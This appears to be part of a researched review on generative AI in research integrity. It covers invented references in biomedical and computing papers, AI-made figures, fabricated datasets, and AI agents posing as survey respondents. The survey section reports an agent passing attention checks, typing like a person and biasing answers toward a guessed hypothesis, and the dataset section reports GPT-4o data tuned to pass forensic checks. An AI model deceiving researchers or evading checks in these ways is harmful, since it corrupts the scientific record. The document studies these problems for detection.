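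Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one grew from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the part of 2026 that the audit covered. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Review articles, which researchers rely on to summarise a field, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

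As in the Cornell-led audit, most of the affected papers had only a few invented references, and 91% had one or two. But in a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. The fabricated references credited real urologists with studies on that narrow topic. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

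The system's precision was 91%, meaning about 9 in 10 of the references it called fabricated really were. If that holds for the whole set, about 360 of the 4,046 were wrongly flagged. The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter gave too little detail about its methods, though the team had validated the system on 500 records.

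### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits cover PubMed Central, and both samples average about 51 references per paper. But Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

The Lancet figure is a rate per paper, so comparing the two estimates requires converting it to a rate per reference. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, or some 393,000 per 10,000 papers. In early 2026, 56.9 of those were fabricated, or about 1 in 6,900. The Cornell-led estimate of 1 in 370 is nearly 19 times higher, even though it is for an earlier date, when the rate was presumably lower.

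The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no PubMed entry, so a reference to it should normally have no identifier and be excluded. It would be included only if it carried another paper's identifier, which could happen if an LLM made up a number already in use or if a publisher's software linked the reference to the nearest match. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suspected the software, reasoning that few journals ask authors to supply PubMed identifiers.

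Whether this could explain the whole gap is a matter of arithmetic. The references without an identifier were 22.7% of the total. If the Cornell-led rate is right for all references and the Lancet rate is right for the 77.3% that Topaz and colleagues checked, the rate x among the excluded ones has to satisfy

0.27% = 0.773 × 0.0145% + 0.227 × x

This gives x ≈ 1.1%, or about 1 in 90, which is almost 80 times the rate among the checked references. About 96% of all invented references would then be in the excluded group. Such an uneven split is plausible because nonexistent papers are the least likely to have an identifier.

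So the restriction could explain the entire gap, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. A direct test would be to draw 1,000 references without PubMed identifiers from papers published in 2025 and search for each one by hand. If the explanation is right, about 11 should turn out to be invented.

Other differences probably contribute. The filters that reduce false positives in the Lancet count must also remove some fabricated references. The Cornell-led count may include real papers cited under heavily reworded titles, which are corrupted rather than invented references. Bienz and colleagues found reworded titles in all four of the 2025 proceedings they checked but in none from 2021, so subtracting an older baseline would not remove them.

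İlter's hand-reviewed rate of about 1 in 690 suggests that the arXiv estimate of 1 in 256 may be too high. But 11 of İlter's 13 fabricated references came from just two papers, so another sample of 50 could easily have given a very different rate.

Nature published its own analysis in April 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the result as tens of thousands of publications from 2025 that may contain invalid references generated by AI. At the Lancet rate for that year, one paper in 458, even 20,000 affected papers would require more than nine million publications, so Nature's estimate fits better with a higher rate. For biomedicine, it seems reasonable to treat the Lancet figure as a minimum and the Cornell-led figure as a rough estimate that could be too high by an unknown amount.

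### Counts at computing conferences

Computer scientists have checked many of their own proceedings, often by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. From about 742,000 citations, they selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences and had titles that matched nothing in the databases. They then checked the 2,950 papers containing them by hand, moving on from each paper once they found an invented reference.

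Only a tenth of the flagged papers contained an invented citation. The share was 5% among papers with one flag and 77% among those with four or more. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the conferences in 2025, 3.7% of papers were affected, and nearly 70% of those were in the main conference or its companion volume rather than in workshops and side tracks. These figures are minimums because citations to other venues mostly went unchecked.

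Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, applied an even stricter test to papers on computing education. They counted a reference only if repeated searches found no such work and it contained demonstrably false information, such as impossible page numbers. The field's main annual symposium had 3 such references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

Estimates for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, differ widely. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, or about 1% of papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that roughly 5% of that year's NeurIPS papers have at least two likely hallucinated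 references.

| Proceedings | Counted by | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | Sakai and colleagues | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 2.59% |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | Xu and colleagues | 0.89% |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Xu and colleagues | 1.61% |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2021 | Bienz and colleagues | none |
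| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | Bienz and colleagues | 3.7% (13 of 353) |
| Computing education symposium, 2026 | Denny and colleagues | 2.3% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | GPTZero | about 1% |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Russinovich and colleagues | about 5%, with two or more each |

The disagreement over NeurIPS comes partly from definitions. Russinovich and colleagues also count references to real papers if the list of authors is substantially wrong. They also relied on an automated checker, RefChecker. When Badalova and Mayr tested it on 104 references, it caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The NeurIPS count leaves out minor discrepancies, so its false-positive rate is probably much lower, but the 5% is still less certain than the figures that people confirmed by hand.

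Xu and colleagues found an invalid citation in between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers in every year from 2020 to 2024. These counts begin before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot be responsible for all of the 1.61% in 2025. One wrong title, for a real paper about a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues traced it to OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review and that most researchers would consider a safe source. Its "cite" button returns the wrong title, which researchers had apparently copied on trust.

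### Two retracted papers

On 17 October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong", whose lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported that at least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, though the journal at first stood by the work. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reported about 24 questionable references. The publisher, Springer Nature, added a note dated 14 November saying that the journal was investigating.

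Paul Yip, an associate dean at the university, was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal for the others. *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (VnExpress) reported that Yip apologised and said the student had used AI to help with the referencing and had not verified the citations. Yip had learned of the problem only when the allegations spread online. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December. Two days later, according to RTHK (2025), the university announced that its investigation had confirmed the AI-generated references, and Yip stepped down as associate dean. About a third of the bibliography was false, though by this account nobody had intended to deceive.

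A high school student in Massachusetts wrote another retracted paper alone, arguing that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care. An ethics journal published it in September 2025 and later investigated concerns about the quality of the work and the accuracy of its references, several of which reportedly did not exist. According to the retraction notice of 28 May 2026, the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references before submission (Retraction Watch, 2026).

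The Hong Kong paper is far from typical. One-third of its references were fake, so a suspicious reader had many chances to find one, whereas most of the papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fakes. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of those papers by the time of the audit.

### Does the timing show that AI is the cause?

In the Hong Kong and Massachusetts cases, there is direct evidence that the authors used AI. For most other papers the evidence is circumstantial, and much of it concerns timing. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but in both large audits, invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024 onward, about 18 months later.

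Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publishing. Journals take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with LLMs in late 2023 would have appeared around mid-2024. This cannot fully explain the delay, because the rise began at about the same time on arXiv, where papers normally appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI search and research assistants began to produce citations automatically. Yet search makes models less likely to invent references, so this would explain the rise only if people were also relying on the tools far more heavily. Perhaps authors at first used chatbots mainly to polish their prose and only later used them to write whole passages, including citations.

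Other evidence links the rise to LLMs more closely. Zhao and colleagues estimated LLM use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and found more invented references in the fields and papers where estimated use was highest. Across fields the correlation was 0.44, so estimated LLM use accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Wording is only a rough guide to how an author worked, which may be why the correlation is not stronger.

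Topaz and colleagues mention two further possible causes: more activity by paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes. Indexing cannot explain the similar rise at computing conferences, which are unrelated to PubMed Central. Paper mills may well account for part of the rise, but they can use LLMs too, so their involvement would not rule out LLM use as a cause.

Authors' statements about their AI use are of little help in identifying citations produced with AI. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none disclosed using it for citations. One paper, whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar, cited a real work with a web link containing a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

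The evidence makes it very likely that LLMs caused most of the increase, but it does not show where any particular reference came from. Sakai and colleagues argue against penalising authors automatically, because authors can copy invented references in good faith.

Since the newest models seldom invent references, the rate in published papers should eventually fall. So far there is little evidence of a slowdown. The Lancet rate rose by 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026, after growing by roughly 30% a quarter on average since 2023, but seven weeks is a short period. The 2026 computing education proceedings had more invented references than those of 2025. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions. None of these counts covers papers written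 after mid-2026, when the newest models would begin to affect the rate.

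## Generated images in scientific papers

### Illustration and evidence

Some images in a scientific paper are evidence themselves, whereas a reference only points to evidence. A micrograph, a photograph taken through a microscope, shows the result of an experiment. So does a western blot, an image in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. "The photos in a scientific paper are data," says Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates suspect images, in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026).

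Other pictures, such as a diagram of how a hormone reaches a cell, explain an idea rather than record data, and readers judge them by their accuracy. If an AI image generator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, puts an arrow in the wrong place in such a diagram, the author can move it without changing the findings. Nobody can correct a generated micrograph of a sample that never existed, because there is no sample to compare it with. The micrograph is made-up data, so the official US definition of fabrication covers it directly, though it may not cover an invented reference.

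AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) describes authenticity as "a documented relationship between an image and the world". By that standard, a micrograph counts as evidence if someone can trace it to a microscope and a sample, however blurred it is. A generated image can't be traced this way, so it doesn't count even if it is sharp.

### Harder cases

Brightening a whole micrograph evenly adds nothing to the recording, but AI sharpening can add edges or textures that were common in the software's training images, whether or not the sample had them. If the paper's argument depends on those details, the software has supplied part of the data. Under official definitions, this would be closer to falsification than to fabrication, because the image began as a real recording. An author who did not know what the software was doing might have made an honest error.

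Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, who co-founded an academic-writing consultancy, warns against tools that remove defects from images, including those built into Photoshop. In a 2026 Nature Careers article that Dementia Researcher reposted, Gewaltig advises anyone who uses one to document exactly how and why the image changed.

Gewaltig is less worried about charts, because researchers can plot their own data first and then ask AI to make the chart more attractive, already knowing what it should look like. Every bar and point must still match the data, and a chart generated without any data is a fabrication. An image generator that repaints the whole chart can shift a bar without warning. Having the AI write plotting code is safer, because the plotting program then takes the positions from the data.

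A graphical abstract, the summary picture that some journals print with an article, is normally an illustration, but *Cell Reports* still bans AI-made ones. Such a picture becomes a problem if it contains something that looks like a micrograph, because readers can't tell whether a microscope recorded that part.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a case study in April 2026, 11 days after publishing it. The case study included a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire, with a tape measure along the top to show their size. A reader on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, noticed that the numbers on the tape were out of order. The authors said that the tape had been crooked in the original photograph and that they had used AI to move it. They also said that they had changed no clinical information and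 had sent the journal their raw images. In their retraction notice, they wrote that they had been "unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation", according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery*.

One commenter there thought a correction with the original photograph would have been more proportionate. If the authors' account is right, the casts were real and the intention was harmless. But readers needed the tape to judge size, so the AI had altered evidence. Readers also had no way of knowing that the AI had changed only the tape.

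### The Frontiers rat and the autism bicycle

The best-known generated figure in a scientific paper is an illustration of a rat. It appeared in a review article about the stem cells that produce sperm, published in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* on 13 February 2024. The rat had four testes and genitals larger than the rest of its body, and the labels included "sserotgomar cells". The article disclosed that its images were made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

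Bik wrote about the paper two days later, in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis*, and concluded that neither the editor nor the two reviewers seemed to have looked at the figures. But one reviewer had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for revisions, according to the publisher's *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024). The authors did not respond, and the journal published the paper anyway. It retracted the paper on 16 February, three days after publication, Gizmodo reported.

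The rat image was inaccurate and should have been caught in editing, but no data were made up and the use of AI was not hidden. Disclosure did not keep the image from being published because nobody acted on its obvious errors.

A similar figure appeared in a much larger journal the following year. On 19 November 2025, Springer Nature's *Scientific Reports* published a paper on diagnosing autism with AI. Its first figure included a bicycle with an impossible seat, a parent whose body merged into a slab, and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". Rafal Marszalek, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two independent reviewers had examined the paper over two rounds and that their reports supported acceptance. Marszalek attributed the decision to "human error" by the handling editor, according to the newsletter post *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*.

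The journal added a warning to the paper after nine days and retracted it in December, as a notice on the preprint, *Bridging the Gap* (2025), confirms. The editors retracted it over concerns about the methods as well as the figure.

### Can experts recognise a generated image?

Anyone can see that these two figures are wrong, but fake images presented as experimental data are harder to recognise. Nadiia Davydiuk, a doctoral researcher in Dresden, used ChatGPT to generate fake microscope images of nanomaterials. Neither Quinn Besford, who leads her research group, nor Matthew Faria, a colleague in Melbourne, could tell them from real images, Chemistry World reported.

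They and their co-authors then surveyed 250 scientists for a paper in *Nature Nanotechnology* (2025). Each participant saw either a real image or a generated version and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), one co-author's research cluster in Hamburg. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, a later article on materials research, gives the experts' accuracy as 40% to 51% and treats this as no better than chance. That comparison is a little rough, because if "unsure" did not count as correct, people who chose it would have scored below 50% without being fooled. Even so, few people would rely on reviewers with that accuracy to detect fake images.

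An earlier experiment had a less discouraging result. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 students 16 images of mouse kidney tissue, half of them generated. The 526 students with training in tissue images classified 69.3% of the images correctly, and the 290 without it 54.5%. Only ten students, all trained, got every image right. A practising pathologist might do better than these "experts", who were mostly undergraduates. But the students knew that some of the images were fake, and a peer reviewer normally has no such warning.

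*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests. It recruited 24 active peer reviewers with doctorates and more than five years' experience. They judged 52 real images, either western blots or photographs of tumours, and 52 AI-altered versions that appeared to show a different result. Their average accuracy was 50.5%. They were no more likely to call a forgery fake than a real image, labelling 38.5% of each as fake.

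Luo and colleagues kept only the forgeries that turned out well, so their result doesn't describe a typical attempt, although a person committing fraud would presumably be just as selective. They tested only two kinds of image, from 16 published studies.

In the 2026 Nature Careers article, Bik says that "we can no longer distinguish fake from real". The newer experiments largely support this for readers who see one image in isolation, and the higher scores in the 2024 study are probably due in part to an older generator. But Bik also found clues, though easily missed ones, that blots posted online by Mikael Elias, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, were generated. An expert who already suspects an image may therefore still find evidence that it is fake. In *When expertise fails*, a study of 31 dermatologists, senior doctors spotted a generated photograph of a skin disease less often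 than trainees did, but could point out its biological inconsistencies once they knew which photograph was fake. The test included only one fake image, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

None of these experiments measures how many generated images journals have actually published.

### What image-screening software looks for

Before image generators, people who faked evidence usually reused or altered real pictures. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016) found wrongly duplicated images in about one in 25 of the more than 20,000 papers that researchers inspected by eye. In November 2026 the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats whose blots had also appeared in 23 unrelated papers, on subjects such as breast cancer and osteoporosis, according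 to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026).

Programs such as Proofig and Imagetwin automate the search for such copies. They separate a figure into its individual images and compare each one with the rest of the manuscript and with a database of published images. According to its maker's list of functions, Proofig can still recognise a rotated, flipped or resized copy, or two images that only partly overlap. Proofig also checks each image for cloning (copying one patch over another) and splicing (joining pieces of different images). Crude edits often leave a straight edge or a repeated patch.

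These checks work well enough for routine use. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals found duplication problems in 248 of 6,416 accepted manuscripts (3.9%). Staff first check each flag to rule out false alarms.

This kind of search misses a newly generated image because it has no earlier copy. Proofig's database holds more than 155 million images, according to Proofig's *Image Integrity Moves Beyond the Life Sciences*, but even a larger database wouldn't contain an image that has never appeared before. An image generated in one piece also has no splices. A search for known fakes likewise misses references invented by LLMs, because they haven't appeared before either.

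The software therefore has to look for statistical traces of generation, such as unusual textures or relationships between neighbouring pixels. Developers train a classifier on real and generated images to tell them apart. Measured error rates are high. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on 48 generated blots and 48 real ones from 2015. It also calculated what share of their positive results would be correct if one blot in 200 were generated.

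| Detector | Fakes caught | Real blots wrongly flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 200 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 45.8% | 1.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 58.3% | 0.6% |

The values in the last column are low because real blots far outnumber fakes. If 50 of 10,000 blots were fake, Is It AI? would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 4,560 real ones. A flag from Illuminarty barely changes the probability that a blot is fake from the 0.5% chance for a blot picked at random.

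Luo and colleagues tested two of the same detectors on newer forgeries. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Is It AI? scored 0.73, compared with 0.90 in Gosselin's test, and Illuminarty scored 0.49. The two tests used different images, so these results are only weak evidence that detectors are failing to keep up with newer forgeries. The best detector in the newer test, AI or Not, scored 0.79.

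Other detectors make the opposite error and pass most generated images as real. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on a new collection of about 73,000 real and 151,000 generated scientific figures. The detectors passed 89% to 100% of the real figures but caught at most 15% of the generated ones. Training detectors on scientific figures helped only with images from generators included in the training. One detector trained on output from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.6% on that generator's figures but 28.4% on OpenAI's. Ordinary image compression also made the detectors less accurate. Most of the collection's topics are in computing, so these results apply more to charts and diagrams than to micrographs.

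Publishers mostly rely on the specialised programs, but there is less evidence about how well these detect generated images. Mike Rossner, an image-integrity consultant, ran Proofig on the *Nature Nanotechnology* paper, and the program missed the fake images. It flagged one figure when Dror Kolodkin-Gal, Proofig's chief executive, ran it on the same paper. Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company tunes the program to raise very few false alarms, to avoid unfair accusations and overwhelming editors, and accepts that it will miss some generated images. Bik finds that both Proofig and Imagetwin "have trouble" with AI images, partly because publishers compress images so heavily that the fine detail is lost.

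Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images could not determine whether an image is misleading. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist, points out in Times Higher Education that a disclosed AI illustration can be legitimate, while a conventionally edited photograph can seriously mislead. If a detector flags an image, that is a reason to ask the authors for the original file.

### Raw files and signed records

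Many people who study fake images would therefore ask for the raw file from the start. This is the file the instrument saved, usually at full resolution and with the settings and time recorded. Besford, Faria and their co-authors want papers to include raw files, which they consider much harder to fake than a picture in a PDF. Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped originals on submission, such as the entire blot, and to flag images with missing metadata.

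Raw files would also protect honest authors. If the *New England Journal of Medicine* had required the original photograph with the submission, its editors could have seen the crooked tape measure and printed the original. Hartung and colleagues add that merely asking for original data seems to deter fraud, and that journals should ask before publication because the files may be impossible to recover later.

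Many raw files open only in software licensed with the instrument, so a reviewer may be unable to look at them. Besford's team wants someone to develop a program that reads all the formats. Missing details are also weak evidence of fraud, since ordinary file conversion can remove them. Rossner wants universities to go further than journals can by keeping raw data in repositories where nobody can alter or delete it.

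A signed capture record is meant to show that a file hasn't changed since the instrument made it. Hartung and colleagues suggest C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin. A camera that supports it computes a short code from the image and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the code, which will not match if even one pixel has changed. Editing software that follows the standard adds its own signed entry, so an honest adjustment remains visible.

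Signing images at capture is a better foundation than detection because it doesn't depend on keeping up with each new generator. But microscopes and blot scanners would have to support the standard, and it can't verify images already published. A signature also doesn't show what was imaged, so a real, signed blot from one experiment can still appear under another experiment's label, much as in the 23 papers that shared the rat study's blots.

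Raw files have a similar limit, especially when they contain numbers instead of pictures. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* argues for making raw data the basis of checking, but also reports that general-purpose chatbots would readily write code to manipulate measurements of crystals and batteries. Raw files make fraud more laborious, but they help investigators detect it only if someone examines them.

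## Invented and synthetic datasets

Most readers of a paper see only averages, error bars and p-values, and trust that someone measured the data behind them. Researchers can also generate such data by computer, often for good reasons.

### When synthetic data become fabricated data

In medicine, synthetic data are usually records that an algorithm generates to imitate the statistical properties of real patients. *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025) describes several uses for them, such as trying out an idea before collecting real data. Researchers can also share them more freely because they carry less risk of identifying anyone. The data from a simulation show what follows from rules the researcher chose, for instance that each infected person in an epidemic infects two others on average. Imputation fills gaps in real data with estimates based on the values researchers did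 collect.

All of these are legitimate if the paper declares them. Danish law defines fabrication as the "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data", according to the University Post, a Copenhagen newspaper.

Suppose a clinic measured the blood pressure of 140 out of 200 patients, and an analyst fills in the other 60 values with the average. The average stays the same, but the values look less spread out, with about 70% of the true variance. The analyst also divides by 200 patients instead of 140, and the two errors together make the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, 30% too small. Better imputation methods add random variation to the estimates and repeat the process several times to preserve the uncertainty about the missing values.

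A dataset of 200 patients might include 60 imputed values. Readers can allow for the imputation if the paper explains it. If the paper instead reports that all 200 patients were measured, those 60 values are fabricated, though an analyst who inherited the file might not realise that anyone had filled the gaps.

Some social scientists simulate survey respondents by asking an LLM to answer a questionnaire as if it were many different people. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* describes the results of such studies as mixed, with some simulated answers close to those of real people and others not. The data are synthetic if a paper discloses that its respondents were simulated, even if the simulation is poor, and fabricated if it presents them as real people. A researcher can also recruit people online in good faith and unknowingly receive answers from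 an AI agent.

A coding assistant that can't find a data file may put in placeholder values so the program will run. This is a reasonable way to test code, but if the researcher doesn't notice and publishes the output, the paper contains fabricated data.

### A fake trial made with GPT-4

The best-known deliberate demonstration dates from November 2023, when Giuseppe Giannaccare, an eye surgeon in Italy, and two colleagues published a letter in *JAMA Ophthalmology*. They used GPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis, which let the model write and run Python code. They asked it to generate records of a clinical trial of two corneal transplants for keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. One operation replaces the full thickness of the cornea and the other leaves the innermost layer in place.

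*ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports that the invented patients saw significantly better after the partial transplant (P<0.001). Such a P value normally means that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the operations worked equally well, but here it showed only that GPT-4 had followed its instructions. According to AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), the data pointed to the wrong conclusion about the operations, and the team wanted to show that anyone could produce such a file in minutes.

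Nature asked two biostatisticians at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the file. They found too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and many patients whose recorded sex did not match their first name. Patients' eyesight before surgery did not correlate with their eyesight afterwards.

In the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Matthias Wjst objected to the alarm in Nature's report, arguing that a credible dataset is much harder to generate. He then joined some of the original team for a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. Of the 304 checks run on these files, 103 found signs of fabrication, such as patients whose first clinic visit fell on a weekend.

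They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these faults and had a customised version of the model make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 checks now found a problem, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Wjst was right that a simple prompt was not enough, but experts who knew the checks could get past them a third of the time. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models write much better code and would probably need less help.

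### What statistical tests can find

The last digit of a measurement usually carries little information, so in a large sample each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. Among 300 patients, about 30 should have an age ending in 7. Suppose that 45 ages end in 7 and another 45 in 8, with the rest spread evenly. A chi-squared test compares each observed count O with its expected count E:

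χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The total here is 18.75, and chance alone would produce a total that large a little less than 3% of the time. That would be a reason to look more closely, but an investigator who runs 30 such tests on real data should expect about one result like it. Real data can also fail the test when nurses round blood pressures to the nearest ten. A forger can pass easily by having a program draw the values at random, which spreads the final digits evenly.

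Correlations are harder to fake because a forger has to know how the measurements relate. For example, people with poor eyesight before an operation tend to have poorer eyesight after it. If a program generates the before and after values separately, each set can have a realistic average and spread, but the correlation between them disappears. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of 300 real patients would practically never show one below 0.1, but a sample of 20 would about 3% of the time. Checking for an expected correlation therefore works badly on small studies. The checker must also know what correlation to expect, and the check fails if the forger specifies the right one.

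Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check papers that publish only summary statistics. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated a product in whole numbers and that their mean score was 3.47. The scores must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of 20 whole-number scores has a mean of 3.47, so the report must contain an error.

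An impossible mean may come from a minor error. If one person skipped the question, 19 scores adding up to 66 give a mean of 3.47, and only the reported sample size is wrong. A typing error could also produce one, so a failed test is a reason to ask for the data.

GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 scores, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a mean invented at random would fail 80% of the time. With 50 scores it would fail half the time, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test is useless. The same is true for 20 people if each answers five questions and the paper averages all the answers. The test also can't be used on measurements such as weight that don't come in whole units.

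Generative AI exposes a more serious weakness in GRIM. The test can catch a made-up mean, but if an LLM makes up 20 scores and a program averages them correctly, the mean will always pass. In the 2023 demonstration, GPT-4 produced individual records first, which is one reason investigators need those records rather than the published summary. Without the records, they can't check final digits or correlations, or notice that the same patient appears twice. Investigators can also use the records to ask the clinic whether a particular patient exists, which can expose even a fake dataset that passes every statistical test.

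### Survey answers from AI agents

A researcher who runs an online survey can't easily check whether a respondent is a real person. Survey platforms pay people small amounts to answer questions, and researchers have long had to filter out careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether those filters still work.

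The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, it received a persona with an age, education, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It imitated human mouse movements and typed one key at a time, with typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading the questions. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and LLMs the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. When asked for the capitals of US states, it got 95.5% right if its persona had a postgraduate degree and 30.0% if the persona had not finished high school.

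Westwood also found that the agent could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. This could do more damage than random answers, which usually make a real effect harder to see. Answers biased toward the hypothesis could make an effect appear where none exists.

Westwood's experiment shows that an AI agent can complete a survey, but not how often agents do. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues point out that Westwood's agent only had to complete a questionnaire. On a paid platform, it would also need an account with a credible history, and the company could compare its behaviour across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't reproduce the result. The journal, PNAS, rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

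Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published a more direct measurement in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (PNAS, October 2026). They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five tests that people almost never failed and agents often did. One checked for typing that was too fast or too regular. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which agents read but people don't see. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms.

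| Respondents | Number | Failed typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

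Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person, while Mechanical Turk's was far higher. Not every failure was necessarily an AI agent, since a person who looks up answers and pastes them in could fail too. A skilled agent could also have passed. Zhang and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of the tests build an agent, and the tests never detected it. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money, but someone who wanted to change the result of a poll might pay that much, and the cost will probably fall.

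Respondents on Mechanical Turk rated using AI to complete surveys as significantly more ethical than people tested in person did. The difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses that had failed a test.

Prolific's own study found lower rates. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, suspects the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers use its detector. The study also used only participants with high approval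 ratings, which may partly explain why its Mechanical Turk rate was lower than Zhang and colleagues' rate.

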